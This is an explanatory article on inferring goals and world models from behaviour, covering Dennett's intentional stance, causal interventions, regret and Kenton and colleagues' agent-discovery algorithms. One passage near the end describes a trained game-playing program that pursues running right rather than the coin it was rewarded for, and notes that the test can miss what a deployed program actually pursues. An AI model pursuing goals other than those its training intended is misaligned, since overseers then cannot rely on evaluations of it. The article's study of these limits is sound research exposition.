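# Discovering agents: what behaviour reveals about goals and internal world models

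## Agents, causal models and regret: the concepts needed

Inferring goals and beliefs from behaviour is a problem in philosophy of mind, decision theory and artificial intelligence research. An observer watches a system, such as an animal, a firm or a computer program, or experiments on its surroundings, and tries to work out what the system's goals are and how it believes the world works. The observer may be unable to see the system's inner workings or may find them too complicated to interpret.

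People draw such inferences every day because they help with prediction. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) give the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that low temperatures make food scarce. That description helps people anticipate how bears might act as the climate changes, without knowing anything about bear brains. Bellot and colleagues ask how much an observer can learn about an AI system's beliefs from its behaviour, and how reliably those beliefs predict what the system will do in a new situation.

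Researchers have developed three formal ways to draw conclusions about an agent from its behaviour. The first is to change a system's surroundings and check whether its behaviour adapts to the new consequences. The second is to derive beliefs from preferences that obey certain consistency rules. The third is to try to prove that any system that performs well across enough environments or goals must carry information about how its environment works. These methods share a small set of terms, most of which can be explained using a heater, a room and a coin as examples.

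### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, asked how a person might predict the next move of a chess-playing computer. Someone who knows the program can follow its instructions, which Dennett called the design stance. Someone with unlimited patience could take the physical stance and trace the electricity through the machine. Most opponents can do neither, so they work out the best move given the rules, the goal of checkmate and the computer's information about the board, and expect the computer to make it. Dennett called this the intentional stance. The observer treats the system as rational, assigns it the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its position, and predicts that it will do whatever would serve those desires if those beliefs were true.

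In 1971 Dennett left open whether the computer really has beliefs, since the predictions are the same whatever the observer calls the states ascribed to it. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) went further and held that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". He anticipated the objection that a lectern behaves exactly like a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. He ruled the lectern out because ascribing beliefs and desires to it adds no predictive power. The observer already knows that the lectern will stay put, and chooses the beliefs and desires to fit.

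Thermostats are harder to classify. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, objects that a single simple mechanism accounts for everything a thermostat does. Its switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70, and an engineer can explain that pattern without treating 68 degrees as a goal. Dennett conceded that the thermostat is a degenerate case. The same mechanism would regulate the water level if it were attached to a water tank, so little about it is specific to temperature. But if an engineer adds an eye that can recognise shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer, each addition makes the inside of the device more complex and leaves fewer other jobs it could do. Dennett therefore holds that successful prediction constrains what goes on inside a system, provided the system is versatile enough.

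Philosophers still disagree about how strongly the usefulness of describing a system as an agent supports the claim that it is one. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) sides with Dennett and treats this usefulness as at least good evidence that AI systems really are intentional agents. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes both Dennett's view and a rival one, on which a system believes something only if some structure inside it reflects the proposition it believes, such as a sentence in an internal language of thought. On Dennett's view, such a structure might be enough for belief but is not necessary.

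A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is perfect for reducing the flow of water, and an observer who has seen only the blocked pipe could describe the rock as aiming at that result. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) contrasts the rock with a firm that sets a price to maximise profit. In a wider pipe, the same rock would let water past, whereas the firm would probably change its price if it learned that customers had become more price-sensitive. The evidence that the firm has a reason for its price is what it would do if its actions had different effects. To get that evidence, an observer needs a precise way to describe changes to the world.

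### Policies, causal models and interventions

Suppose a thermostat reads a room's temperature each morning and switches a heater on for the day if the reading is below 18 degrees. That rule is the thermostat's policy. A policy turns what a system observes, and any goal it receives, into actions. The part of a policy that governs a single decision is a decision rule. This thermostat makes only one decision, so its policy has one decision rule. A controller that also worked the blinds would have two.

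A causal model consists of variables and equations, and each equation describes how one variable depends on its direct causes. Write M for the morning temperature, H for the heater (1 for on, 0 for off) and E for the evening temperature. If the heater adds 5 degrees and nothing else affects the room, the model has two equations:

- H = 1 if M is below 18, and H = 0 otherwise
- E = M + 5H

The model's graph has an arrow from M to H, because the thermostat responds to the morning temperature, and arrows from M and H to E. Most causal models also include unobserved variables, such as a draught from the corridor, to allow for chance.

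On a 14-degree morning the heater comes on and the evening temperature is 19. On a 20-degree morning the heater stays off and the evening temperature is 20. Someone who only logged such days might conclude that heaters go with cooler evenings. To find out what the heater does, the experimenter has to intervene. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes an intervention as overriding the normal equation for one variable and leaving all the other equations alone. Here the experimenter holds the heater off on a 14-degree morning, whatever the thermostat reads. The arrow from M to H disappears and the evening temperature is 14 instead of 19, so the heater's effect is 5 degrees. Randomised drug trials rest on the same idea. Patients' education and insurance no longer affect who takes the drug, because a coin flip determines it.

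An experimenter can also change how a variable responds to its causes, instead of fixing its value. The mathematician Lionel Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, imagines a thermostat with its output wired to an air conditioner. In the model above, the second equation becomes E = M − 5H. On a 14-degree morning the thermostat still signals "on", and by evening the room has cooled to 9 degrees. The thermostat's policy is the same as it was before the rewiring. A controller that could learn about the new wiring, and then kept the air conditioner off on cold mornings, would have a different policy after the change, just as the firm would have a different price. Kenton and colleagues record such dependences in a mechanised causal graph, which adds a variable for how each original variable responds to its causes.

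### Preferences, expected utility and regret

Decision theory begins with a preference relation, a ranking that specifies, for any two options, whether an agent finds one at least as good as the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* notes that many economists identify preferences with choices or dispositions to choose, while most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. On the second view, an observer of behaviour sees the choices but not the preferences themselves.

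Ann can choose between two bets on a coin. One pays a prize if the coin lands heads, the other pays the same prize if it lands tails, and she prefers the bet on heads. Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. Here, the prize has a utility of 1 and winning nothing has a utility of 0. The expected utility of a bet is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. If Ann thinks heads has a probability of 0.7, the bet on heads has an expected utility of 0.7 and the bet on tails 0.3, so her preference makes sense. An observer who knows only her preference can infer that she considers heads more likely than tails.

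The backward step requires assuming that Ann values the prize equally however the coin lands. Suppose the prize is worth 3 to her after heads and 1 after tails, and she puts the probability of heads at 0.3. The bet on heads has an expected utility of 0.9 and the bet on tails 0.7, so she still bets on heads even though she thinks tails is more likely. Levine makes the general point that, without further assumptions, the same behaviour fits many pairings of a goal with a model of the world.

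Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, define regret as the expected utility an agent loses relative to an optimal policy. If the prize is again worth 1 either way, and the coin in fact lands heads 40% of the time, Ann's bet on heads has a true expected utility of 0.4. A bet on tails would have had 0.6, so her regret is 0.2. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use a proportional version for goals that an agent either achieves or misses. Ann wins 40% of the time when she could have won 60%, so by this measure she falls short by a third.

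Ann's preference was consistent with her beliefs, but she still incurred regret because her beliefs about the coin were wrong. An evaluator can check whether a set of preferences is consistent without knowing the true probabilities or deciding what counts as a good outcome, but calculating regret requires both.

### As-if, recoverable and internal models

A world model is information sufficient to predict the effects of actions in an environment. For the heated room, the equation E = M + 5H would be enough. A system can "have" such a model in three different senses.

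An as-if model is one that an observer can attribute to a system because it fits the system's choices. Richens, Abel and colleagues point out that an observer may be able to assign a world model and a utility function even to a policy that picks its actions at random. For example, an observer can describe a controller that flips a coin every morning to decide whether to run the heater as maximising expected utility with a model in which the heater makes no difference. Both settings then look equally good, so a coin flip is as sensible a way to choose as any. The description fits every choice the controller will ever make, but its model is wrong about the heater's effect on the room. No calculation could recover the real effect from the controller's policy, because the policy would be identical if the heater cooled the room or did nothing at all. The controller contains a coin-flipping device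 and no representation of temperature, so it has an as-if model but no world model in any stronger sense.

A competent system's behaviour can also fit several as-if models. Bellot and colleagues describe a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B to make a good outcome as likely as possible. In the environment it knows, B works for 60% of patients and A for 40%, and the system has learned both effects exactly. Then every patient also takes a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one particular value. Bellot and colleagues write down two causal models that both fit everything observed before the change. After the change, B works for 80% of patients and A for 20% in one model, while A works for 80% and B for 40% in the other. The models differ in their predictions for patients whose blood pressure would otherwise have been different, because no earlier observation shows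 how those patients fare at the new value. An observer cannot tell which model to attribute to the system, and so cannot predict which treatment it will choose.

A recoverable model is an accurate world model that someone can compute from a system's policy. Suppose a heating controller accepts a target temperature and always picks the setting, on or off, that brings the room closer to the target by evening. On a 14-degree morning, an observer tries different targets and finds that the controller leaves the heater off for targets below 16.5 degrees and turns it on for targets above. The observer knows that an unheated room stays at 14. At a target of 16.5, both settings must leave the room equally far from the target, so the heater must bring the room to 19, adding 5 degrees. The observer can infer this from the controller's choices because they know the controller is good at its job.

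This controller might be just a long printed table that pairs every morning temperature and target with a switch position. The table doesn't contain the figure of 5 degrees, and no part of the controller predicts an evening temperature. An internal model is a world model that a system holds in its internal state and uses to produce its behaviour, and the printed table has none. Some researchers reserve the term "world model" for something like an internal model. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) requires an internal belief about the possible states of the world, a mechanism that updates the belief from observations, and a way to predict what actions will do.

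Researchers generally look for an internal model by examining the inside of a system. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which the language model GPT-OSS-20B had to navigate a grid. The experimenters trained small classifiers, called probes, to read a map of the grid from the model's internal activations, then checked whether the model's moves made sense on that map. An agent that misses its goal may still be acting sensibly on a mistaken map. Reading a map from the activations shows that they contain the information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether a system uses a representation, interpretability researchers alter it and see whether behaviour changes as though the world itself had changed.

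Internal models can be wrong. In Levine's example, a delivery drone sets a pizza down in traffic because its map labels a highway as the customer's address. The map produces the drone's behaviour, but nobody could compute an accurate map of the town from where the pizzas land.

The three inferences require different inputs and produce different results. Kenton and colleagues' causal method returns a game graph, a causal graph that labels each variable as chance, decision or utility and assigns the decisions and utilities to agents. The best-known argument from consistent preferences is a theorem the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. The argument from competence has two rows in the table below because Richens and Everitt vary the environment, while Richens, Abel and colleagues vary the goal.

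| Starting point | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation to interventions | How variables behave when an experimenter sets their values or changes how they depend on their causes | A game graph |
| Consistent preferences | A ranking of a very large set of possible acts, in line with the axioms | Probabilities and utilities that fit the ranking; in some later versions, a causal model |
| Low regret across changed environments | A known utility function, and the agent's policy under each of many interventions | An approximate causal model of the variables that affect utility |
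| Low regret across many goals | A single policy that accepts goals and has a limited failure rate on them | The approximate probability of each next state, given the current state and action |

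## How interventions on mechanisms reveal decisions and goals

Researchers can work out an AI system's incentives from the arrows in a game graph of the system. Their conclusions depend on the graph being accurate, which they often assume without much justification. In *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose testing this by experiment, using a definition of an agent as, roughly, a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

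Decision theory usually starts with a decision-maker and an objective, and works out which policy serves the objective best. This definition can be applied without knowing either in advance, because the experiment is meant to find both. The definition also depends on what a system would do in other conditions, so it excludes a rock that happens to fit a pipe. The rock might count as an agent under a definition based on how compactly a goal describes a system's actual behaviour.

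Kenton and colleagues need a way to distinguish systems that change because of what their behaviour leads to from other systems that change. A puddle freezes when the temperature drops, but it doesn't freeze in order to bring anything about, so this change doesn't make it an agent.

### A mouse on an icy floor

Their main example has three squares in a row, with a mouse in the middle one. D is the mouse's choice to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips to the opposite side otherwise. X is its final position. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise, and the mouse has to choose before it knows which. U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The causal graph has arrows from D to X and from X to U.

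A mouse that goes right gets the cheese if it lands on the right and the cheese is there, or if it slips to the left and the cheese is there instead. The probability of getting the cheese is therefore 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. For a mouse that goes left, the probability is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30, so going right is better.

Now suppose the experimenter changes the ice, the placement of the cheese, or both:

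| Chance of landing on the chosen side (p) | Chance that the cheese is on the right (q) | Chance of cheese after going right | Chance of cheese after going left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

In general, the advantage of going right over going left is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). It changes sign when one of the two probabilities crosses 0.5, and changes back if the other crosses too. A smaller change may not affect the choice. If q falls from 0.9 to 0.6, going right still finds the cheese 55% of the time and going left 45%, so the mouse has no reason to switch. If either probability is exactly 0.5, both directions are equally good.

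An observer who sees only the original set-up can't tell a mouse that goes right for the cheese from a clockwork mouse that can only turn right. The difference appears when the experimenter moves the cheese to the left and gives the mouse a chance to find out.

### Variables and their mechanisms

To include the ice and the placement of the cheese, Kenton and colleagues draw a mechanised causal graph. They call the original variables object-level variables and the added ones mechanism variables, which they write with a tilde:

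- D̃ is the mouse's decision rule, which determines how it chooses a direction.
- X̃ determines how the mouse's position depends on its choice, and p describes its setting.
- Ũ determines how getting the cheese depends on the mouse's position, and q describes its setting.

The graph still has the arrows D → X → U, along with an arrow from each mechanism to the variable it governs. It can also have arrows between mechanisms, which represent adaptation. The mouse's decision rule depends on both the ice and the placement of the cheese, so the graph has arrows from X̃ to D̃ and from Ũ to D̃.

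These two arrows seem to run backwards. The mouse chooses before it slips and slips before it eats, yet the way the slipping and eating work affects how it chooses. Kenton and colleagues connect this with Scott Garrabrant's description of agents as a way for the future to influence the past. The mouse learned about the ice and the cheese beforehand, so nothing travels back in time. *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective* (Ånestrand, 2024) gives the everyday example of people brushing their teeth because they know it makes decay less likely. The way teeth decay influences how often people brush, which in turn affects their teeth.

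Much work in causal machine learning assumes that arrows like these do not exist. Under the principle of independent causal mechanisms, changing how one variable depends on its causes does not change the other mechanisms. For example, the range of altitudes differs between countries, but the physical law that relates altitude to air temperature is the same everywhere. A decision rule, however, depends on how other parts of the world work. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the principle fails for agents' decision rules and for any mechanism that matters to them, so methods that rely on it may give wrong results on data from social life or from AI systems in training.

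Kenton and colleagues allow loops among mechanisms but not among ordinary variables. For example, two competing firms might each set prices by a rule that depends on the other's rule. The equations for such a loop may have no solution or several, just as a game may have several equilibria, but Kenton and colleagues assume exactly one solution.

### Interventions that a system can and cannot adapt to

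An experimenter can interfere with the mouse's position at either level. On a single trial, the experimenter could pick the mouse up after it has moved and put it in the left-hand square, which sets X directly. The mouse's decision rule is still "go right", and on that trial it gets the cheese with probability 0.1. The experimenter could instead re-lay the ice so that p is 0.25 on every trial from now on. That changes X̃, and a mouse that learns about the new floor will start going left.

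Mechanised graphs come from *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023), which distinguishes post-policy interventions, made after agents have chosen their policies, from pre-policy interventions, which agents know about when they choose. In its running example, a worker decides whether to go to university and a firm's automated hiring system decides whether to offer a job. If someone forces the worker to attend after both policies are in place, the hiring system will treat the degree as before. If both sides know beforehand that a lottery will determine who attends, a degree is no evidence of how hard-working a person is, and the firm may want a different hiring rule. An analyst can predict the effect of a post-policy intervention by solving the original game and then changing the outcome, and the effect of a pre-policy intervention by changing the game before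 solving it.

Hammond and colleagues represent post-policy interventions as changes to ordinary variables and pre-policy interventions as changes to mechanisms. The later paper *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) covers cases in between by allowing each agent to see some interventions and not others, so that one agent can adapt to a change while another does not. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines what an agent intends by how it would adapt its behaviour to relevant interventions.

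Kenton and colleagues make the idea of measuring or setting a mouse's decision rule more concrete by imagining that someone puts the mouse into the same three squares again and again, and that it can adapt only between trials. A mechanism intervention is a change that applies to every trial, while an object-level intervention affects just one trial after the mouse has stopped learning. To measure the decision rule, the experimenter waits until learning has stopped and records the mouse's choices over a large number of trials (strictly, an infinite number).

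*Discovering Agents* also shows how arrows between mechanisms can arise from ordinary learning. Consider a program that repeatedly chooses one of several slot machines and receives a payout. Its rule for choosing in round two depends on the round-one payout, which depended on the machines' odds. If a modeller leaves the round-one choice and payout out of the graph, this indirect route becomes a direct arrow from the odds to the rule. The modeller then merges the two rounds' copies of each mechanism, which leaves a graph with one choice, one payout, and an arrow from the odds to the rule.

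Tom Everitt, one of the researchers behind the definition, said in the discussion of Kenton and colleagues' announcement that they should probably have given this derivation more prominence, because it provides a natural way to divide variables into the two levels. Ånestrand develops it into a general framework that starts from a step-by-step model of learning and derives a graph of how the system behaves after learning settles. The framework addresses a gap in the original definition, which does not specify what makes a variable a mechanism, as MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*.

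### Algorithm 1: finding the arrows

Algorithm 1 produces a mechanised causal graph from the results of interventions. It begins with what Kenton and colleagues call leave-one-out causal discovery. To check for an arrow from one variable to another, the experimenter fixes every other variable and changes the possible cause. If the possible effect changes under any setting of the fixed variables, the experimenter draws the arrow. This gives the correct graph almost by definition, because an arrow in a causal model means that one variable depends on another when everything else stays the same.

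The mouse example has six variables, counting the mechanisms, and therefore 30 possible arrows. There is no direct arrow from D to U, because the mouse's choice affects its chance of getting the cheese only through its position. If the experimenter fixes that position, say in the right-hand square, the mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.9 whichever way it tried to go.

To test for an arrow from X̃ to D̃, the experimenter holds q at 0.9 and lets the mouse get used to a floor with p = 0.75. The mouse goes right. With p = 0.25 it goes left, so the arrow exists. If q had been held at 0.5, both directions would have been equally good and the mouse would have had no reason to switch. This is why the algorithm has to try different settings of the fixed variables. Fixing D, X and U as well doesn't affect the result, because those interventions take effect after the mouse has settled on its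 rule.

In the other direction, imposing a new decision rule on the mouse does not affect the ice or the placement of the cheese. The procedure finds seven arrows: two between the ordinary variables, three linking each mechanism to its own variable, and two into the decision rule from the mechanisms for position and cheese.

The number of experiments grows quickly with the number of variables. Zachary Kenton estimated that the running time would grow with the square of the number of variables, which matches the number of pairs to check. As written, however, the procedure also goes through every combination of values for the remaining variables. If each of the mouse's six variables had only two settings, there would be 16 combinations for every pair. Kenton and colleagues note that more efficient methods exist for systems that meet further assumptions. Everitt argued in the discussion of Kenton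 and colleagues' post that the definition's main value doesn't depend on such shortcuts, because being able to run the experiment in principle is enough to give claims about agents a clear meaning.

### Two cuts that separate goals from means

So far the graph shows that the mouse adapts to the ice and to the placement of the cheese, but not that it wants the cheese and cares about its own position only as a way of getting it. To find out, Algorithm 1 applies two more tests to each arrow between mechanisms.

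For the goal cut, the experimenter stops the candidate goal variable from affecting any other variable. If the system still adapts to changes in the mechanism that determines the candidate goal, it cares about that variable for some reason other than its effects.

In the decision cut, the experimenter takes a variable that might be a decision and removes its effects on all other variables. A system that was adapting for the sake of those effects should then stop adapting.

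An arrow is a terminal edge if the adaptation continues after the goal cut and stops after the decision cut. In a critique on the forum LessWrong, Roman Leventov pointed out that Kenton and colleagues' informal explanation of the decision cut is confusing because it suggests looking for a response that continues. Their formal definition requires the response to stop.

The experimenter has to make both cuts at the level of mechanisms, so that the system can learn about them. If the experimenter secretly disconnected the cheese from the mouse's position on a single trial, the mouse would still adjust its rule to the ice, because as far as it knew, its position mattered. The experimenter might then wrongly conclude that the mouse valued being in a particular square.

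To make the goal cut on the mouse's position, the experimenter flips a coin at the end of each trial and gives the mouse cheese if the coin lands heads, wherever the mouse is. Once the mouse has learned this, the experimenter changes p from 0.75 to 0.25. Before the experimenter introduced the coin, that change would have made the mouse switch direction. Now the mouse gets cheese half the time whether it goes left or right and whether or not it slips, so its decision rule stays the same. The arrow from X̃ to D̃ is therefore real but not terminal, because the mouse cares where it ends up only if its position affects whether it eats.

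Getting the cheese has no further effects in this model, so there is nothing to remove for the goal cut, and the mouse still switches direction when q changes from 0.9 to 0.1. To make the decision cut, the experimenter tilts the floor so that the mouse always ends up in the right-hand square, whichever way it tries to go. The chance of cheese is now q for both choices. When q falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the mouse eats much less often, but it would do no better by going left, so its rule stays the same. The arrow from Ũ to D̃ is therefore terminal.

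The decision cut doesn't change the labels in this example, but it is needed to exclude cases like the puddle. Suppose the cage also contains a water bowl, and chilling the bowl makes the floor icier. This adds an arrow from the mechanism for freezing water to the mechanism for the mouse's position. The goal cut leaves this arrow in place because the frozen bowl has no effects in the model. For the decision cut, the experimenter again hands out the cheese by coin flip, so the mouse's position has no consequences. Chilling the bowl still makes the floor icier, because this never depended on what happened to the mouse. The arrow therefore remains, and the algorithm does not label it as terminal.

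### Algorithm 2: from terminal edges to agents

Algorithm 2 turns the labelled graph into a game graph. A variable is a decision if its mechanism has an incoming terminal edge, and a utility if its mechanism has an outgoing one. All other variables are chance variables. The algorithm then removes the mechanisms, leaving the original variables and the arrows between them.

In the mouse example there is one terminal edge, from Ũ to D̃. The direction the mouse chooses is therefore a decision, getting the cheese is a utility, and the mouse's position is a chance variable. The experimenter has found an agent and its goal without being told which variable was which or looking inside the mouse.

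The algorithm groups decisions by following the terminal edges in either direction and assigning everything it can reach to the same agent. For example, a mouse that needs two moves to reach one piece of cheese makes two decisions. The mechanism for each decision has a terminal edge from the mechanism for getting the cheese, so the algorithm assigns both decisions to one agent. If two mice are in separate cages, each with its own cheese, the terminal edges form two unconnected groups, and the algorithm identifies two agents.

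The method can also find no decisions or goals. Kenton and colleagues consider three variables, where the first causes the second and the second causes the third. No mechanism depends on any other, so there are no terminal edges, and the result is an ordinary causal graph.

An agent's decision can be found under fairly weak conditions. The model has to contain one of the agent's utilities, or a variable on the causal path to one, that matters enough to shape the agent's behaviour. The experimenter needs an intervention large enough to change which policy is best, and the agent has to be able to respond to it. If any of these conditions fails, a real agent may go unnoticed. A mouse that still goes to the right after the cheese has moved might be clockwork, but it might also not know about the move yet, or q might have dropped only to 0.6, too little to change the best policy. Adaptation is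 therefore stronger evidence for an agent than a lack of adaptation is against one.

These conditions don't prevent false positives, in which the algorithm identifies a decision that isn't there. Kenton and colleagues need stronger assumptions to show that the whole game graph is correct.

### The five assumptions and the proof

An experimenter who applies Algorithm 1 and then Algorithm 2 to a system of agents with decisions and utilities will obtain the system's true game graph, provided the system meets five assumptions (Theorem 1).

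| | Assumption | Role in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each agent's decisions and utilities form a single connected group, with at least one of each, and no two agents' groups are connected. | Ensures that every decision can affect some utility of the same agent, and that one group means one agent |
| 2 | Whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms, every agent does the best it can in every situation, given what the other agents do. | Ensures that an agent changes its decision rule when a different action becomes better |
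| 3 | An agent with several equally good decision rules always picks the one that comes first in a fixed order. | Prevents an agent from switching rules when nothing is at stake |
| 4 | Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges. | Prevents the algorithm from mistaking other variables for decisions |
| 5 | The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way. | Allows the experimenter to set up the cases that the proof needs |

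Kenton and colleagues make Assumption 1 because an agent might have two unrelated sets of decisions. No experiment could then show whether the sets belonged to one agent or two, so they count them as two agents. The assumption also excludes two agents with the same utility, and Kenton and colleagues consider it more restrictive than the other four.

Assumption 2 requires the agent both to know about every change the experimenter makes to the mechanisms and to respond perfectly. A mouse that learned slowly or sometimes chose the worse direction would violate the assumption.

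The proof begins with the arrows between the ordinary variables. Leave-one-out discovery finds causal arrows, but in a game graph an arrow into a decision means that the agent has certain information when it decides. If the mouse can smell the cheese but has no use for the smell, an experimenter who watched its choices would see no connection between them and the smell. Under Assumption 5, the experimenter can impose a decision rule that depends on the smell, such as "go left if the smell is strong", so there is also a causal arrow from the smell to the decision.

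The next step is to show that the algorithm doesn't miss any decisions. By Assumption 1, any agent's decision can affect one of the agent's utilities along a route that doesn't pass through another. Using Assumption 5, the experimenter makes each variable on the route copy the one before it, and makes everything else independent of the decision. Action 1 now produces a utility of 1 and action 0 produces a utility of 0, so the agent chooses action 1 by Assumption 2.

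Then the experimenter reverses the last link, so that action 0 produces the utility of 1, and cuts the utility off from any effects it has (the goal cut). The agent switches to action 0, so its decision rule still responds to a change in how the utility works. If the experimenter makes the decision cut instead, every decision rule gives the same expected utility, and by Assumption 3 the agent keeps the same rule however the utility's mechanism changes. These two results show that the edge is terminal, and Algorithm 2 correctly identifies the decision and the utility.

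In the first arrangement for the mouse, the floor has no ice and the cheese is always on the right, so p and q are both 1. Reversing the last link means moving the cheese permanently to the left. The mouse goes right in the first case and left in the second.

The proof also has to show that the algorithm never mislabels something as a decision. The algorithm labels a variable as a decision only if its mechanism has an incoming terminal edge, and by Assumption 4, only real decisions have such edges. Kenton and colleagues describe the assumption as a weak form of the principle of independent causal mechanisms, and it is plausible for floors and water bowls. Still, this part of the theorem assumes nearly everything it concludes. The proof that the algorithm finds real decisions is more informative, because it derives a visible change in behaviour from the claim that an agent is optimising something.

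For utilities, the argument is by contradiction. Suppose a variable that isn't a utility, such as the mouse's position, had an outgoing terminal edge. By Assumption 4, the edge would have to lead to the mechanism of a decision. By Assumptions 2 and 3, an agent changes its decision rule only when what it can expect to gain changes. The experimenter has fixed every other mechanism except the decision rule, so changing the position's mechanism could affect the agent's expected utility only through the position. But the position isn't a utility, and the goal cut has removed its effects on everything else. The agent's expected utility therefore doesn't depend on the position, so the decision rule stays the same and the terminal edge cannot exist.

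Once the decisions and utilities are correctly identified, every remaining variable must be a chance variable. The same results show which decisions and utilities belong to each agent. A terminal edge runs from a utility to a decision exactly when the decision can affect the utility. Under Assumption 1, following these edges leads to all of one agent's decisions and utilities and to no other agent's.

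Theorem 1 shows that if a system already contains agents in the sense of decision theory, the experiment would find them and what they value. The theorem does not cover how an agent comes to adapt. A mouse that learned by trial and error and a mouse that reasoned about ice and cheese would produce the same game graph, as long as both ended up choosing the best direction after every change.

Assumption 5 would also be hard to satisfy outside a simulation. An experimenter could easily lay new ice, but would also need to be able to impose any decision rule on the mouse. Kenton and colleagues suggest that automatic discovery is most realistic in settings such as software, where experiments are easy to run.

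### Algorithm 3: translating back

Algorithm 3 reverses Algorithm 2. It derives the mechanised causal graph from a game graph, so someone with a game graph can predict which changes to the mechanisms would make an agent adapt.

The algorithm starts by adding a mechanism for every variable. To decide which mechanisms influence a decision rule, it uses a test that the computer scientists Daphne Koller and Brian Milch developed for games. One decision rule is strategically relevant to another if changing the first can change which version of the second is best. Hammond and colleagues extend this idea to the mechanisms of variables that aren't decisions. Whether a mechanism is relevant depends on the shape of the game graph. In the mouse example, how slippery the floor is matters because learning it would change someone's estimate of the mouse's chance of getting the cheese, even if they already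 knew which way the mouse went. The algorithm therefore draws an arrow from X̃ to D̃, and for similar reasons another from Ũ to D̃.

Finally, the algorithm labels an arrow as terminal if it comes from the mechanism of one of the agent's utilities and the decision can affect that utility by a path that doesn't pass through another of the agent's utilities. Only the arrow from Ũ meets both conditions, so the algorithm recovers the mouse's original mechanised graph.

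Theorem 2 shows that, under the five assumptions, translating a game graph into a mechanised graph and back always gives the original game graph. Starting from a mechanised graph doesn't always return the original, because a game graph can hold less information. For example, Algorithm 2 removes the arrow from the water bowl to the floor, and Algorithm 3 can't restore it from the game graph. Theorem 3 therefore requires any mechanism that depends on another mechanism to also have an incoming terminal edge, which means that only decision rules depend on other mechanisms.

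## What the causal test counts as an agent, and where it fails

A finished thermostat fails the causal test because its policy stays the same when someone rewires it to cool the room. Kenton and colleagues accept this result, but add that the designers would probably have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring. The system made up of the thermostat and the process that created it does adapt, so it counts as an agent.

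For most programs trained by reinforcement learning, the causal test counts the training process as an agent but not the frozen policy it produces. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and a training procedure makes the rewarded ones more likely. Suppose a developer trains a simulated mouse while the cheese is usually on the right, then freezes its policy. When the cheese moves to the left, the mouse still goes right. If the developer runs the training again with the cheese on the left, the new mouse goes left.

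### Agency inherited from a designer or a training process

In the forum discussion of Kenton and colleagues' announcement, a commenter asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a desire to save its queen. A co-author replied that humans with a different evolutionary history would have had different reflexes. On this view, evolution made the decision, and the reflex gets its agency from evolution much as a thermostat gets its agency from its designers. The same reasoning applies to the ant's decision to fight. The co-author wanted to reserve the term "proper agents" for systems that adapt without help from whatever made them. Humans would qualify, because they can adjust to a new environment without evolving again, but ants probably would not.

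In the same discussion, Roman Leventov objected that most readers think of agents as physical objects, and that a system combined with the history of its creation is a strange kind of object. The combination can also pass the test when the object contributes nothing to the adaptation. A plumber who cuts a stone to block a pipe would have cut a larger one for a wider pipe, so the plumber and stone together adapt, while an identical stone that washed in by accident does not. The test seems right about the plumber, but its result gives no reason to treat the stone as an agent.

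The test has a more serious problem when a trained program does something other than what its training rewarded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a game-playing program that learned to run to the right through a level instead of collecting the coin it was meant to get. If an experimenter moved the coin and retrained the program each time, the new policies would probably reach the coin, and the test would label getting the coin as the utility, even though the frozen policy ignores it. Applied to a training process, the test identifies what the training selects for. Anyone worried about a program already in use needs to know what that program pursues, which may be different.

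A frozen policy can still respond to what it observes. A simulated mouse with a fixed rule of walking towards the cheese it sees will go left or right as the cheese moves. But if the experimenter reverses the controls, so that "left" moves the mouse right, it walks away from the cheese every time. The causal test is whether the mouse adapts its behaviour to the reversed controls.

### Models that learn from their input

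The causal test is harder to apply to language models because they can change their behaviour without any change to their weights, the numbers that training sets. Suppose a model plays the mouse's game in text and reads that the controls now work in reverse. If it switches direction, it is unclear whether its policy has adapted.

Whether a frozen language model's policy changes when it reads an announcement that the game has changed depends on what counts as the policy. If the policy is the complete rule that takes any text to a choice, the announcement is one more observation and the policy stays the same. If the policy is the decision rule the model follows after reading the announcement, it has changed. The slot-machine example in *Discovering Agents* favours the second description. The program there never changes its code, yet Kenton and colleagues treat its rule for round two as adapting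 to the machines' odds, because it depends on the payout in round one. A frozen model that learns from earlier text in its input does the same thing. *Agency from a causal perspective*, a later post by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues from the same research group, accordingly ranks language models among the systems that learn from others, partly because people can teach them things in the prompt.

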